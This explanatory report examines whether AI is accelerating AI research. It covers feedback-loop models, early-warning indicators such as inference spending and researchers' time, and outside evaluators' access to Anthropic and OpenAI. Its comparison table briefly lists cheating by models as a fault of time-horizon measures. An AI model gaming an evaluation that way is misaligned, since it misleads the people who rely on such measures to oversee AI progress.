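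To calculate the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff numbers and the supply of chips have grown about threefold a year. The return is therefore ln(3) ÷ ln(3), or 1, which means that companies have had to triple their effort every year just to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

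The capability response comes from comparing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the compute used to train them. The score rises by about 4.5 points each time compute doubles (about 6.5 points per unit of natural log compute). Cunningham and colleagues assume that improving algorithmic efficiency by some factor raises the score as much as increasing compute by the same factor.

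They had almost no direct evidence about the research response, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the product of the three terms to exceed 1. With the other two terms at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

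To see whether recent progress comes close, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had since reported an uplift of about 4x. Spread over 16 points, this gives

research response = ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09

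Loop strength, the product of all three terms, is then about 0.56 (1 × 0.087 × 6.5). For it to reach 1, research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold over those 16 points, rather than fourfold.

A point on the ECI has no fixed meaning, but the calculation avoids this problem. If Epoch AI doubled the number of points on the scale, the research response per point would halve and the capability response would double, leaving their product unchanged. Stretching only part of the scale would still distort the result, because the two responses come from different ranges of models.

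### How much the answer depends on the uplift figure

The 4x figure comes from a staff poll that probably overstated the gain. Also, respondents were judging Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points end at Opus 4.8.

A larger problem is that staff uplift captures only part of research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If staff also account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold (the cube root of 4).

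Both problems make the 0.09 estimate too high, but averaging over 16 points could make it too low. Early coding agents may have helped little, and most of the gain may have come from later models. If the staff's whole 4x gain came in the last eight points, the research response for that period would be 0.17, above the required 0.15.

| Uplift | ECI points over which it arrived | Staff's share of research effort | Research response | Loop strength |
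|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 16 | All | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 2x | 16 | All | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 4x | 16 | One third | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 4x | 8 | All | 0.17 | 1.13 |
| 4x | 8 | One third | 0.06 | 0.38 |

Most of these results are well below 1, and the only one above 1 treats staff uplift as if it were total research effort. The results weakly support the view that feedback was not yet self-sustaining. In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

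The other two terms are also uncertain. Some estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency are as high as tenfold a year. If research effort only tripled, the return to research would be 2.1, and a research response of 0.07 would be enough. The 4x uplift over 16 points would then meet that threshold.

However, changing one term usually means changing another. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and training compute tripled, a capability response of 6.5 would raise the ECI by 22 points a year, but it has risen by about 14. Lowering the capability response to 4.1 would match the trend, but the required research response would then be 0.12 and the same uplift would fall short. If efficiency instead grew threefold a year, the original value of 6.5 would give 14 points a year, so the paper's choices are at least consistent with one another.

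The capability response could also be much lower when compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a company has enough training compute to use them. With compute fixed, capability would eventually stop rising however good the algorithms became, and the feedback loop would break. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies kept doing larger ones. If compute were fixed, they would have reason to look for algorithms that made better use of small runs.

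### Doubling the pace with a loop strength below 1

A company could cross an automation threshold without reaching self-sustaining acceleration. Feedback too weak to sustain acceleration on its own can still add a great deal to the progress that comes from growth in staff and compute.

Suppose that the return to research is 1, the loop strength is 0.5, and a company's staff, experiment compute and training compute all triple every year. Without help from AI, its algorithmic efficiency would triple each year too. With feedback, efficiency can settle at 27-fold growth a year:

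- Effective compute grows 81-fold a year (27 from efficiency × 3 from training compute).
- At a loop strength of 0.5, more capable AI raises research effort by the square root of this, or ninefold.
- Growth in staff and experiment compute adds a factor of three, so total research effort grows 27-fold.
- With a return to research of 1, this is enough to make efficiency grow 27-fold.

Anthropic gives an 81-fold rise in effective compute as an example of a doubled rate of progress. A loop strength of 0.5 could therefore be enough to cross the company's acceleration threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of 0.56 is slightly higher. Progress would speed up gradually, and a chip shortage could keep it from reaching the faster pace. Still, a company could be close to its threshold even if an estimate shows that acceleration is not self-sustaining.

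### Burtsev's reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. Burtsev applies the same idea to gains in AI capability:

R = (share of gain transmitted × recursive gain) ÷ hardening of the frontier

The recursive gain is how much a small improvement in capability could raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. The share transmitted is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, training and deployment to reach a later system. Hardening is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult.

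Suppose an improvement could make research 3% more productive, but only 60% of that gain is realized, leaving 1.8%. If the same improvement makes further progress 1.5% harder, R is 1.8/1.5, or 1.2. The effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1, as it is here, and fade when R is below 1.

People can remain involved without lowering the share of the gain that is transmitted. If researchers check AI-written code quickly and use what works, they transmit most of the gain. A fully automated system could transmit less if most of its results failed their tests.

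#### Amplification that nobody can see

Even when R is above 1, improvements may grow slowly. Suppose a lucky discovery puts a company slightly ahead of the path its models would otherwise have followed. When R is close to 1, this small lead changes at a rate of approximately

growth rate = vs(R − 1) ÷ (1 + vsRT)

Here v is the pace of progress, s is the hardening rate, and T is the feedback delay, the time an improvement takes to raise research productivity.

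If vs is 1 a year, R is 1.2 and T is half a year, the lead grows at a rate of 0.2 ÷ 1.6, or 0.125 a year, and doubles in about 5.5 years. In that time, a company would go from one month ahead of its old path to two, if nothing else changed.

If R were 0.8 instead, a lead of one ECI point would shrink to about 0.87 points after one year, compared with growing to about 1.13 in the first case. That difference of about a quarter of a point is far too small to detect, since Epoch AI's margin of error for a single model can span almost seven points. Feedback could be self-amplifying for years without anyone being able to tell from model scores.

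The delay also limits how fast a lead can grow. With R at 1.2 and a delay of half a year, a lead would take at least about 1.9 years to double, even with extra staff and chips. To double its lead faster, a company would have to strengthen the feedback or shorten the delay, for example by training new models more often.

#### Fast progress without self-amplification

The pace of progress affects how quickly a lead grows or shrinks, but not whether R is above 1. If a company hires more researchers and buys more chips, its models may improve three times as fast while R stays at 0.8. Scores would rise steeply even though the effect of each improvement on later research was fading.

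A new method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI, for example, links the faster progress since 2024 to reasoning models. So neither a steep trend nor a steady one can show whether the strength of the feedback is above or below 1.

In Burtsev's scenarios, the effect of feedback can be large whether or not R exceeds 1. In all of them, research gets harder as capability approaches a fixed limit. Without feedback, AI takes 24 years to reach the halfway point, which Burtsev uses to represent artificial general intelligence. With weak feedback, AI gets there 2.7 years sooner, although R never exceeds 1. With stronger feedback, AI gets there in about 13 years, although R peaks at only about 1.06 and falls back below 1 well before then.

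Nobody has directly measured the strength of the feedback or how quickly progress gets harder, so Burtsev chose values to illustrate different possibilities, and the resulting dates are not forecasts. The scenarios do show that self-amplification can be temporary. It ends once progress becomes hard enough, although a scientific breakthrough could open up new improvements and restart it.

#### Feedback between companies

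AI companies also learn from one another by reading papers, hiring each other's staff and using the same tools. In Burtsev's model, the whole field can amplify improvements even if no company could do so alone.

Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number (R) of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, for a combined R of 1.1. An evaluator who measured only one company's internal feedback would conclude that improvements were fading, when across the two companies they were growing. METR's assessment of Anthropic could not have determined whether improvements were growing across the whole field, because it covered only one company.

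### How the two models differ

The two conditions have the same basic form, and Burtsev calls them closely related. If capability in Burtsev's model meant the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, R would equal the loop strength in Cunningham and colleagues' model, and their estimate of 0.56 would also be an estimate of R. But Burtsev defines capability by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of research tasks, which may not improve at the same rate as training efficiency.

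Cunningham and colleagues combine the recursive gain and the share transmitted into a single research response, which is practical because analysts can then use one figure for AI's effect on research. But separating them helps explain sudden changes. If AI-written experiments are waiting for human review, a company could raise the share transmitted by automating the review. R might then go from 0.8 to 1.2 with no improvement in the models.

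Burtsev's model includes a delay, while the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues assumes that better AI helps research immediately. The delay doesn't change the level that feedback has to reach, but it slows the growth that follows. Without a delay, capability would reach infinity in a finite time if the loop strength stayed above 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes has been neglected.

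Both conditions apply only to one moment, because feedback can strengthen or weaken over time. For example, feedback that is self-sustaining today could weaken next year if compute ran short. Repeating the estimate with the same method as new models appear is therefore more useful than making it once.

### Reasons to think the feedback is still weak

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If this refers to the same loop strength that Cunningham and colleagues calibrate at 0.56, it implies a much lower value of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. That range includes the 0.19 that results from treating staff as only a third of research effort.

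Naam also points to OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was only about 15 minutes. Naam would have expected this length to be about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, extrapolating from benchmark scores.

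This is good evidence that AI could not yet do long research projects alone. It is weaker evidence about how strong the feedback is, because an agent that needs help can still save a researcher a lot of time.

Diminishing returns are a more direct objection. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents soon ran out of easy improvements in METR's NanoGPT tests, which suggests that running more agents adds little.

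Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. The loop strength might exceed 1 while AI works through these improvements and then fall, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

A shortage of compute for experiments could also keep the research response close to zero, however much uplift staff report. Data may be another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite the argument that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, including better filtering of training text. Filtering probably gives a one-time boost, though AI could help produce new training tasks.

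In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Benjamin Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

### Signs that the feedback is getting stronger

Research productivity probably responds more strongly to model improvements now than it did with earlier models. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which could do useful research work. An average over past models will therefore tend to understate how strong the feedback is now.

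Anthropic's staff have since reported larger gains. In informal polls and interviews for METR's assessment, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was twice the gain staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

The doubling may be more reliable than the 12x figure. If staff overstated their productivity by the same factor both times, dividing one answer by the other cancels the error. With Cunningham and colleagues' values, a real doubling of research effort would meet the self-sustaining condition if the newer model was less than about 4.5 ECI points ahead of Mythos 5.

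The size of that gap is not public. Anthropic's earlier trend on its own version of the index was about 13.6 points a year, and METR estimates that the pace has since risen 1.9-fold, to about 26 points a year. At that pace, 4.5 points take about two months. If the models were three months of progress apart, the research response would be about 0.11, and lower after allowing for other inputs to research. The polls are therefore consistent with stronger feedback than before, but they don't establish that the feedback has become self-sustaining.

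METR also reported no significant bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This matters because METR could examine Anthropic's internal data, which Naam could not. But thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agrees with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could accelerate further by default. Both can be true because AI's feedback into research can strengthen while people still make the most important contributions.

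The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a much larger change once AI matches the best human researchers. Noahpinion quotes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because it could practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. He estimates that an automated researcher, working faster than a person and around the clock, would do about 50 times as much work each week. The comparison with mathematics is weaker for research decisions that are hard to check, and experiments might still have to wait for chips.

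Better models can also strengthen the feedback by bringing in more revenue, which companies can spend on chips and data for the next generation. Cunningham and colleagues leave this revenue effect out of their calibration because they expect large economic effects to be slower, though they think it is already happening within individual companies. Progress could keep accelerating even if the research loop alone stayed below 1, as long as revenue and investment could pay for the extra compute.

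In a stock-market filing in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. METR's estimate that progress has doubled does not show that the acceleration will compound, because with a loop strength of 0.5, the acceleration could reach the same doubling and then level off.

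## Which measures could move first, and who can see them

To estimate how strongly AI feeds back into AI research, an analyst needs to know how companies divide their money, chips and staff time, which outsiders can mostly only guess. Changes in these inputs may also serve as early warnings, because a company changes how it does research before that research changes its models.

A good early-warning measure meets four tests:

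- It changes before the rate of AI progress does.
- A known mechanism links it to that rate.
- It seldom changes for unrelated reasons, so false alarms are rare.
- It reaches someone who can act on it while there is still time.

False alarms are a bigger problem when the event is rare. Suppose an acceleration begins in one quarter out of 20. A measure sets off an alarm in 80% of the quarters when one begins, and in 10% of the others. Over 20 quarters, that averages 0.8 true alarms and 1.9 false ones, so only about 30% of alarms are real. If an observer waits until two such measures agree, about 77% of alarms are real, but the pair misses over a third of accelerations. The figures for the pair assume that the two measures' errors are independent. The release of a new model could raise spending on agents and cut the time staff spend coding in the same week, and the second measure would then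 add little information.

Chan and colleagues also recommend using measures in combination. They propose 14, several of which concern how well people oversee AI rather than how fast research goes. They warn that many of the 14 are lagging indicators, which record automation only after it has happened.

But a measure that lags automation can still give months of notice before released models start to improve faster, because research findings take months to reach a released model.

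### How researchers spend their time

Chan and colleagues suggest software that monitors what researchers do on their screens and uses AI to sort that activity into categories, such as writing code, designing experiments, directing AI tools and reviewing AI's output. The company would track the share of time researchers spend on each. A large shift from doing the work to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation.

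A change in how researchers spend their time would be weak evidence of acceleration by itself. Suppose researchers used to spend 24 hours a week writing code, and now spend four hours writing it and 20 reviewing code from AI. If they end up with three times as much working code, they can run experiments sooner. If they end up with no more than before, because checking the code takes as long as writing it used to, they have gained nothing. The time records would be identical in both cases, so the company would also have to count what the hours produced.

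A rise in the time staff spend on work that AI does badly, such as choosing research questions, would be more informative. It would suggest that people were moving to the part of the research cycle that still limits its speed. But this time could also rise because staff do more planning between large training runs. Comparing the same stage of successive runs would remove some of this effect. A change in company priorities could shift the hours too, and the software would miss any thinking that people do away from their computers.

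### Headcount

If AI does more of the research, a company may need fewer researchers, so Chan and colleagues list falling headcount as a sign of automation. They also explain that headcount could rise instead, because until AI can do everything, it makes each researcher more productive, which can make hiring more worthwhile. Either change could also have unrelated causes, such as a shift in funding or strategy.

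The mix of jobs may be more informative. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report on CSET's 2025 workshop, gives the example of a company that lays off entry-level research engineers and hires research scientists. This could mean the company expects AI to take over the engineering soon. But the mix may change late, because a company can sideline staff before it changes whom it hires and fires.

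Another possible sign is a widening gap between the most and least productive researchers, if some people get much more out of AI than others. Salaries are one way to estimate this gap, but the salary gap could also widen because rival companies are bidding for a few well-known scientists.

Headcount does have one advantage, which is that outsiders can estimate it from sources such as LinkedIn.

### Compute and spending

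AI companies use their chips to train models, run experiments, serve customers and run agents for their own staff. Chan and colleagues would look for a shift in chip use towards inference for the company's own work, especially relative to inference for customers. If internal and customer inference both triple, the company may simply have grown.

Agents can't do research without inference, so the link between this measure and their work is clear. The measure can also move quickly. OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in six months. But internal use could rise because the latest model needs more compute to run, or because a company that has lost customers has spare chips. More efficient inference would cause the opposite error, lowering the measure even as agents do more work. If agents use 10% of research compute, then do twice as much work at a quarter of the compute per task, their share falls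 to about 5%.

Toner and colleagues suggest a finer comparison, between the compute used for experiments designed mainly by people and for those designed mainly by AI. The split could show how far a company's leaders trust AI to decide what to try. A rise in AI's share would be a warning that one of the main human bottlenecks was easing, but the share could also rise because agents were running many small variations that nobody would otherwise have bothered to test.

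Capital share is a simpler measure:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

As AI replaces labour, spending should move from salaries to compute. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research salaries and $3 billion on compute, for a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its compute spending, the share rises to 86%, whether the extra $3 billion pays for agents or for a larger training run. Higher chip prices or waste would also raise the share. Capital share is easy to collect because companies already record these costs for budgets and taxes. But it is a poor warning sign unless the company separates inference from training.

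### Who makes the decisions

The measures above could all miss an important change. Chan and colleagues point out that automating the last human activity holding research back, such as setting the overall direction, could speed up progress dramatically but hardly change the measures. For example, if that activity took up 2% of researchers' time, a measure of how they spend their hours could move by only two percentage points.

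Their survey of high-stakes decisions suits this case better. Staff would complete it whenever the company launched a large training run, divided compute between teams or decided to release a model. They would report whether AI had drafted documents, analysed data, proposed the options or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes.

A rise in adopted AI recommendations would be the most relevant signal, since AI could draft every memo without affecting what the company tries next. Even so, people might adopt a recommendation because they had already reached the same conclusion or had stopped checking, and AI's involvement doesn't guarantee good decisions. Researchers might also understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and a company may make too few major decisions in a quarter to show a trend.

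A list of what AI may do without human approval could change even earlier, because a company has to give agents permission to launch large training runs, for example, before they can start any. But practice may differ from the formal rules, since managers may grant exceptions freely or approve every request without reading it.

Ajeya Cotra of METR prefers to measure how AI is used in practice. In an interview summarised in Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, she recommends tracking the share of pull requests for which AI does most of the writing and most of the reviewing. This would show when human review stops limiting how fast code is merged. But the share could also rise because a company relaxed its review rules for low-risk code, which would have little effect on research.

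Toner and colleagues describe research work as a ladder that rises from engineering to running experiments, then coming up with ideas, then strategy and leadership. They expect little data on AI's progress at the top until shortly before full automation. As a partial workaround, they suggest measuring how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs. This assumes that the time between lower rungs helps predict the time between higher ones, which nobody has established.

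### The data that economists have asked for

In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the least certain term is the research response, which is how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable. One way to estimate it is from a company's accounts:

research response = value of capability × inference's share of research spending

A cost-conscious company moves money between staff, experiments and inference until an extra dollar buys the same amount of research from each. An input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, which makes the share a useful measure. If inference takes up 20% of the budget, 1% more AI labour adds 0.2% to research effort.

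The value of capability expresses an improvement in a model as an equivalent increase in inference. Cunningham and colleagues derive a value of 0.15 to 0.3, meaning one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth roughly 15% to 30% more inference. Given their other estimates, self-sustaining acceleration requires a research response of about 0.15.

| Inference's share of research spending | Research response if capability is worth 0.15 | If it is worth 0.3 |
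|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.3 |

On these figures, feedback can't sustain acceleration until inference takes up at least half of research spending. The estimate of 0.09 from Anthropic's staff poll would correspond to a share of 30% to 60%. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the actual share at any company. If companies published this share every quarter, observers could estimate how far each company was from meeting the condition for sustained acceleration and how fast it was approaching it.

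The 50% figure is still only a rough guide. The value of capability comes from two studies that used different tasks and older models. If a company misjudges how useful its agents are, its spending reflects that belief, not what the agents actually contribute.

An analyst could use the same accounts to calculate how fast total research effort is growing, before the extra effort has produced better models. Suppose staff make up 30% of research spending and double in a year, compute for experiments makes up 60% and triples, and inference makes up 10% and grows tenfold. Research effort then grows about threefold (2^0.3 × 3^0.6 × 10^0.1), compared with 2.7-fold if inference had only tripled.

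Total spending in dollars is harder to interpret, because compute gets cheaper while wages don't. If a company doubles its compute spending while the price halves, it gets four times as much compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish a price index for their research inputs along with their spending. They also want separate figures for researchers and engineers, and the training compute of models released since 2024.

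#### Experiments on whole teams

Accounts can't show what would happen if a company had more AI labour but no more chips. To find out, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute for experiments. This would be expensive, but varying AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper.

Suppose teams with double the AI budget make 5% more findings than teams with no increase, teams with double the compute make 30% more, and teams with double of both make 70% more. The company would learn that a shortage of compute was limiting its agents. If it later got enough compute, it should expect research to speed up even if its models didn't improve.

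Such a trial would come closer to measuring the pace of research than trials of individual developers, which time separate tasks. But each team might make only a few findings in a quarter, and someone would have to judge how important they were. Cotra also wants companies to run randomised trials when they introduce new AI products internally.

### Whether efficiency and spending are leading indicators

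In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR gave algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs as examples of "more leading indicators". METR did not explain why these would change earlier than other measures. Toner and colleagues instead classify this kind of evidence as trailing, because a model has to gain an ability before a company can use it.

Both descriptions can be right, because usually a model gains an ability, staff use it, research becomes more efficient, and then a better model comes out. Spending and efficiency therefore change after test results but before the scores of released models. They may also change well before AI can replace a researcher, which is what Anthropic's staff survey asked about.

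A company can measure algorithmic efficiency by training small models with its old and new methods and comparing how much compute each method needs to reach the same performance. The table is based on the assumption that this efficiency normally triples every year.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Efficiency gain in a year | Compute needed after three months, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
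| Normal | 3-fold | 76% |
| Double | 9-fold | 58% |
| Triple | 27-fold | 44% |

In Anthropic's example figures, the tripled pace is the pace needed to reach the company's acceleration threshold. The gap between 76% and 44% is large enough that a company might notice it within a quarter, although one lucky discovery could have the same effect. By then research has already sped up, so efficiency changes before better models are released but not before research accelerates.

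Efficiency gains measured in small runs can also be misleading. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between transformers, the design behind today's language models, and an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at one scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. A company that tested only the smaller scale would have measured less than a quarter of the larger gain. Efficiency can also improve without raising the best achievable performance. For example, the compute needed to score 50% on a test might fall each year while the highest score stayed at 75%.

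Outsiders have to infer efficiency from released models, which takes months longer and requires compute figures that many leading companies stopped publishing in 2024. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Analysts can use it to estimate efficiency only if they also know the training compute.

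Spending can change before efficiency does, and a company's planned budget could give even earlier warning. But a rise in total spending doesn't show whether AI is speeding up the research. The part of spending most closely tied to AI's contribution is inference for research. CSET's workshop report marks measurements of research progress as both especially valuable and easy to collect, but doesn't mark the distribution of spending as either.

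### What outsiders get to see

AI companies hold nearly all of this evidence. Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that public knowledge of AI research automation depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information". Companies have little incentive to collect data that is hard to gather, and some of the data is commercially sensitive. They may also publish whatever supports the story they want to tell investors.

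More data might not settle the matter either. The workshop's participants disagreed about how AI research works, so they could interpret the same evidence differently. If automation rose and progress stayed steady, one person might conclude that AI research had hit a lasting limit, while another might see one last bottleneck before a rapid acceleration. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an extreme acceleration in advance, but they still consider better data worth having.

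Companies also control when test scores become public. They usually publish scores when they release a model, so a company could hold back a much stronger model without outsiders knowing. Cotra suggests that companies publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

#### Public or confidential reporting

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for several measures, including compute use, capital share and high-stakes decisions, possibly with industry-wide totals. This could persuade companies to share more. But an industry total can hide a large change at one company. If four equally large companies each spend 10% of their research budget on inference, and one of them raises that to 40%, the industry figure rises only to 17.5%.

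Cotra doubts that combining the companies' data into totals would protect their secrets, because there are so few companies that people could guess whose data was whose. She sees some appeal in a government agency with powers like those of a central bank, but thinks public disclosure would probably be more useful. Researchers are still working out which measures to use and how to read them, and a small agency might struggle to do that quickly or to convince others that its alarm was real.

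A company can also share evidence privately with an outside reviewer who publishes the conclusions.

### The terms of METR's review

METR's review of the February report is an example of this arrangement. Anthropic gave a small METR team a private document containing an internal review of the report, details of the staff survey and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR found that the private information was meaningful evidence of lower risk but did not establish on its own that the risk was very low.

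METR and Anthropic had a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review before publication. METR was free to indicate any removals, but Anthropic made none. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

A company's right to veto a review creates a selection effect even if the company never uses it, because readers can't know whether a more damaging review would have been published. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have known to ask why if none had appeared.

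The process was also slow compared with the changes it was meant to assess. METR began its official review on 6 March 2026, sent Anthropic a draft on 14 April and published in May. Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, covered events only up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like "quite a while". He adds that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of that report but had not done so.

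### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, and committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of what others did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give the same access. The passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) lists the evaluators' tasks as checking safety practices, reporting incidents and helping to assess whether models and training processes are safe. It does not list measuring the pace of research, but Amodei describes the access as the key step in verifying any commitments about pace.

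Such access could greatly shorten the delay. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some of the most severe risks, which may arise while a company is still using the model only internally. A speedup in AI research would also begin at that stage.

#### What followed at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. It also listed information about compute and training among the things the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. This information is much of the data an outsider would need to calculate efficiency or the share of spending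 that goes to inference.

METR's evaluators had access to Anthropic's compute figures for their November assessment, but the assessment has many redactions, and the public still can't check the conclusions they drew from those figures.

#### What followed at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for what it calls a first phase. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He hopes OpenAI will build on it until it meets the full commitment.

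OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for violating its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, staff who fear for their jobs may be less willing to tell evaluators about changes that do not yet appear in formal data.

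#### How independent the evaluators are

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. But its reviews have publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, which is some evidence that it isn't too close. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can warn people about an acceleration but can't make a company slow down.

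Money creates a similar problem. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled standards exist for access, reporting or funding.

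### What the law requires

The laws that CSET and Chan et al. examined in early 2026 required very little of this data. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but they can do this without publishing any figures on time, spending or the pace of research. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute for the models it covers, which could help with estimates of efficiency.

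Toner and colleagues judged that SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI did little to make indicators of research automation visible. They add that EU law may not reach models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. SB 53 does protect some whistleblowers, which could help if staff saw a dangerous acceleration that their company was hiding. The White House Accord of September 2026, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, is voluntary.

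The US government could require companies to report indicators privately, possibly under the Defense Production Act. But some workshop participants with government experience said companies already share information informally, and a strict legal duty might lead their lawyers to limit that sharing. A law could also keep companies reporting today's measures after better ones appear.

### The measures compared

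In the table, a measure leads if it can change before the rate of progress in finished models does. The delay is a rough estimate of how long whoever holds the data would need to notice a change. Publication usually adds weeks or months.

| Measure | What it records | Does it lead? | Delay | Main fault | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials of developers | Time per task with and without AI | Possibly | Months | People and tasks with the most to gain stay out | Whoever runs the trial |
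| Staff surveys | Self-reported uplift | Possibly | Days to weeks | People misjudge AI's effect, and the bias can change | Companies and survey researchers |
| AI's share of code | Lines that AI writes | Yes, at first | Days | Uninformative near 100% | Companies |
| Code merged per engineer | Quantity of code | Possibly | Days | Quantity is not value | Companies |
| Code that AI writes and reviews | Work without human review | Possibly | Days | Depends on review policy | Companies |
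| Anthropic's automation index | Share of research that AI leads | Not in 2025–26 | Weeks to months | Misses gains from AI that assists people | Anthropic |
| Spending on agents | How much staff use agents | Yes | Days | Rises with prices and novelty | Companies |
| Human help per agent task | How far agents can work alone | Possibly | Weeks | Depends on which tasks staff choose | Companies |
| Research-task benchmarks | Success on tasks with a clear score | Yes | Days to weeks | Saturation | Companies and outside testers |
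| Next-step test | Judgement about what to try | Possibly | Weeks | Moments chosen to favour the model | Anthropic |
| Time horizon | Length of task a model can complete | Possibly | Weeks to months | Too few long tasks, and cheating | METR and companies |
| Expenditure horizon | Budget up to which agents match people | Possibly | Weeks | Uncertain human costs and a single test problem | METR |
| Shadow evaluations | Answers to open research questions | Not in 2025–26 | Months | Very few cases | Outside researchers |
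| Capability index trend | Rate at which model scores rise | No | Months to over a year | Does not identify the cause | Public for released models, companies for the rest |
| Efficiency in small runs | Compute saved by new methods | Yes, but after research speeds up | Weeks | Can miss gains that appear only at scale | Companies |
| Efficiency of released models | The same, inferred from outside | No | Many months | Unknown training compute | Outside analysts |
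| Feedback strength | Whether gains lead to larger gains | In principle | Depends on the inputs | Research response is almost unmeasured | Analysts, using company data |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity | Yes | Weeks | Does not record what the hours produce | Companies that track it |
| Headcount | Number and type of research staff | Unlikely | Months | Could rise or fall | Companies, with outside estimates |
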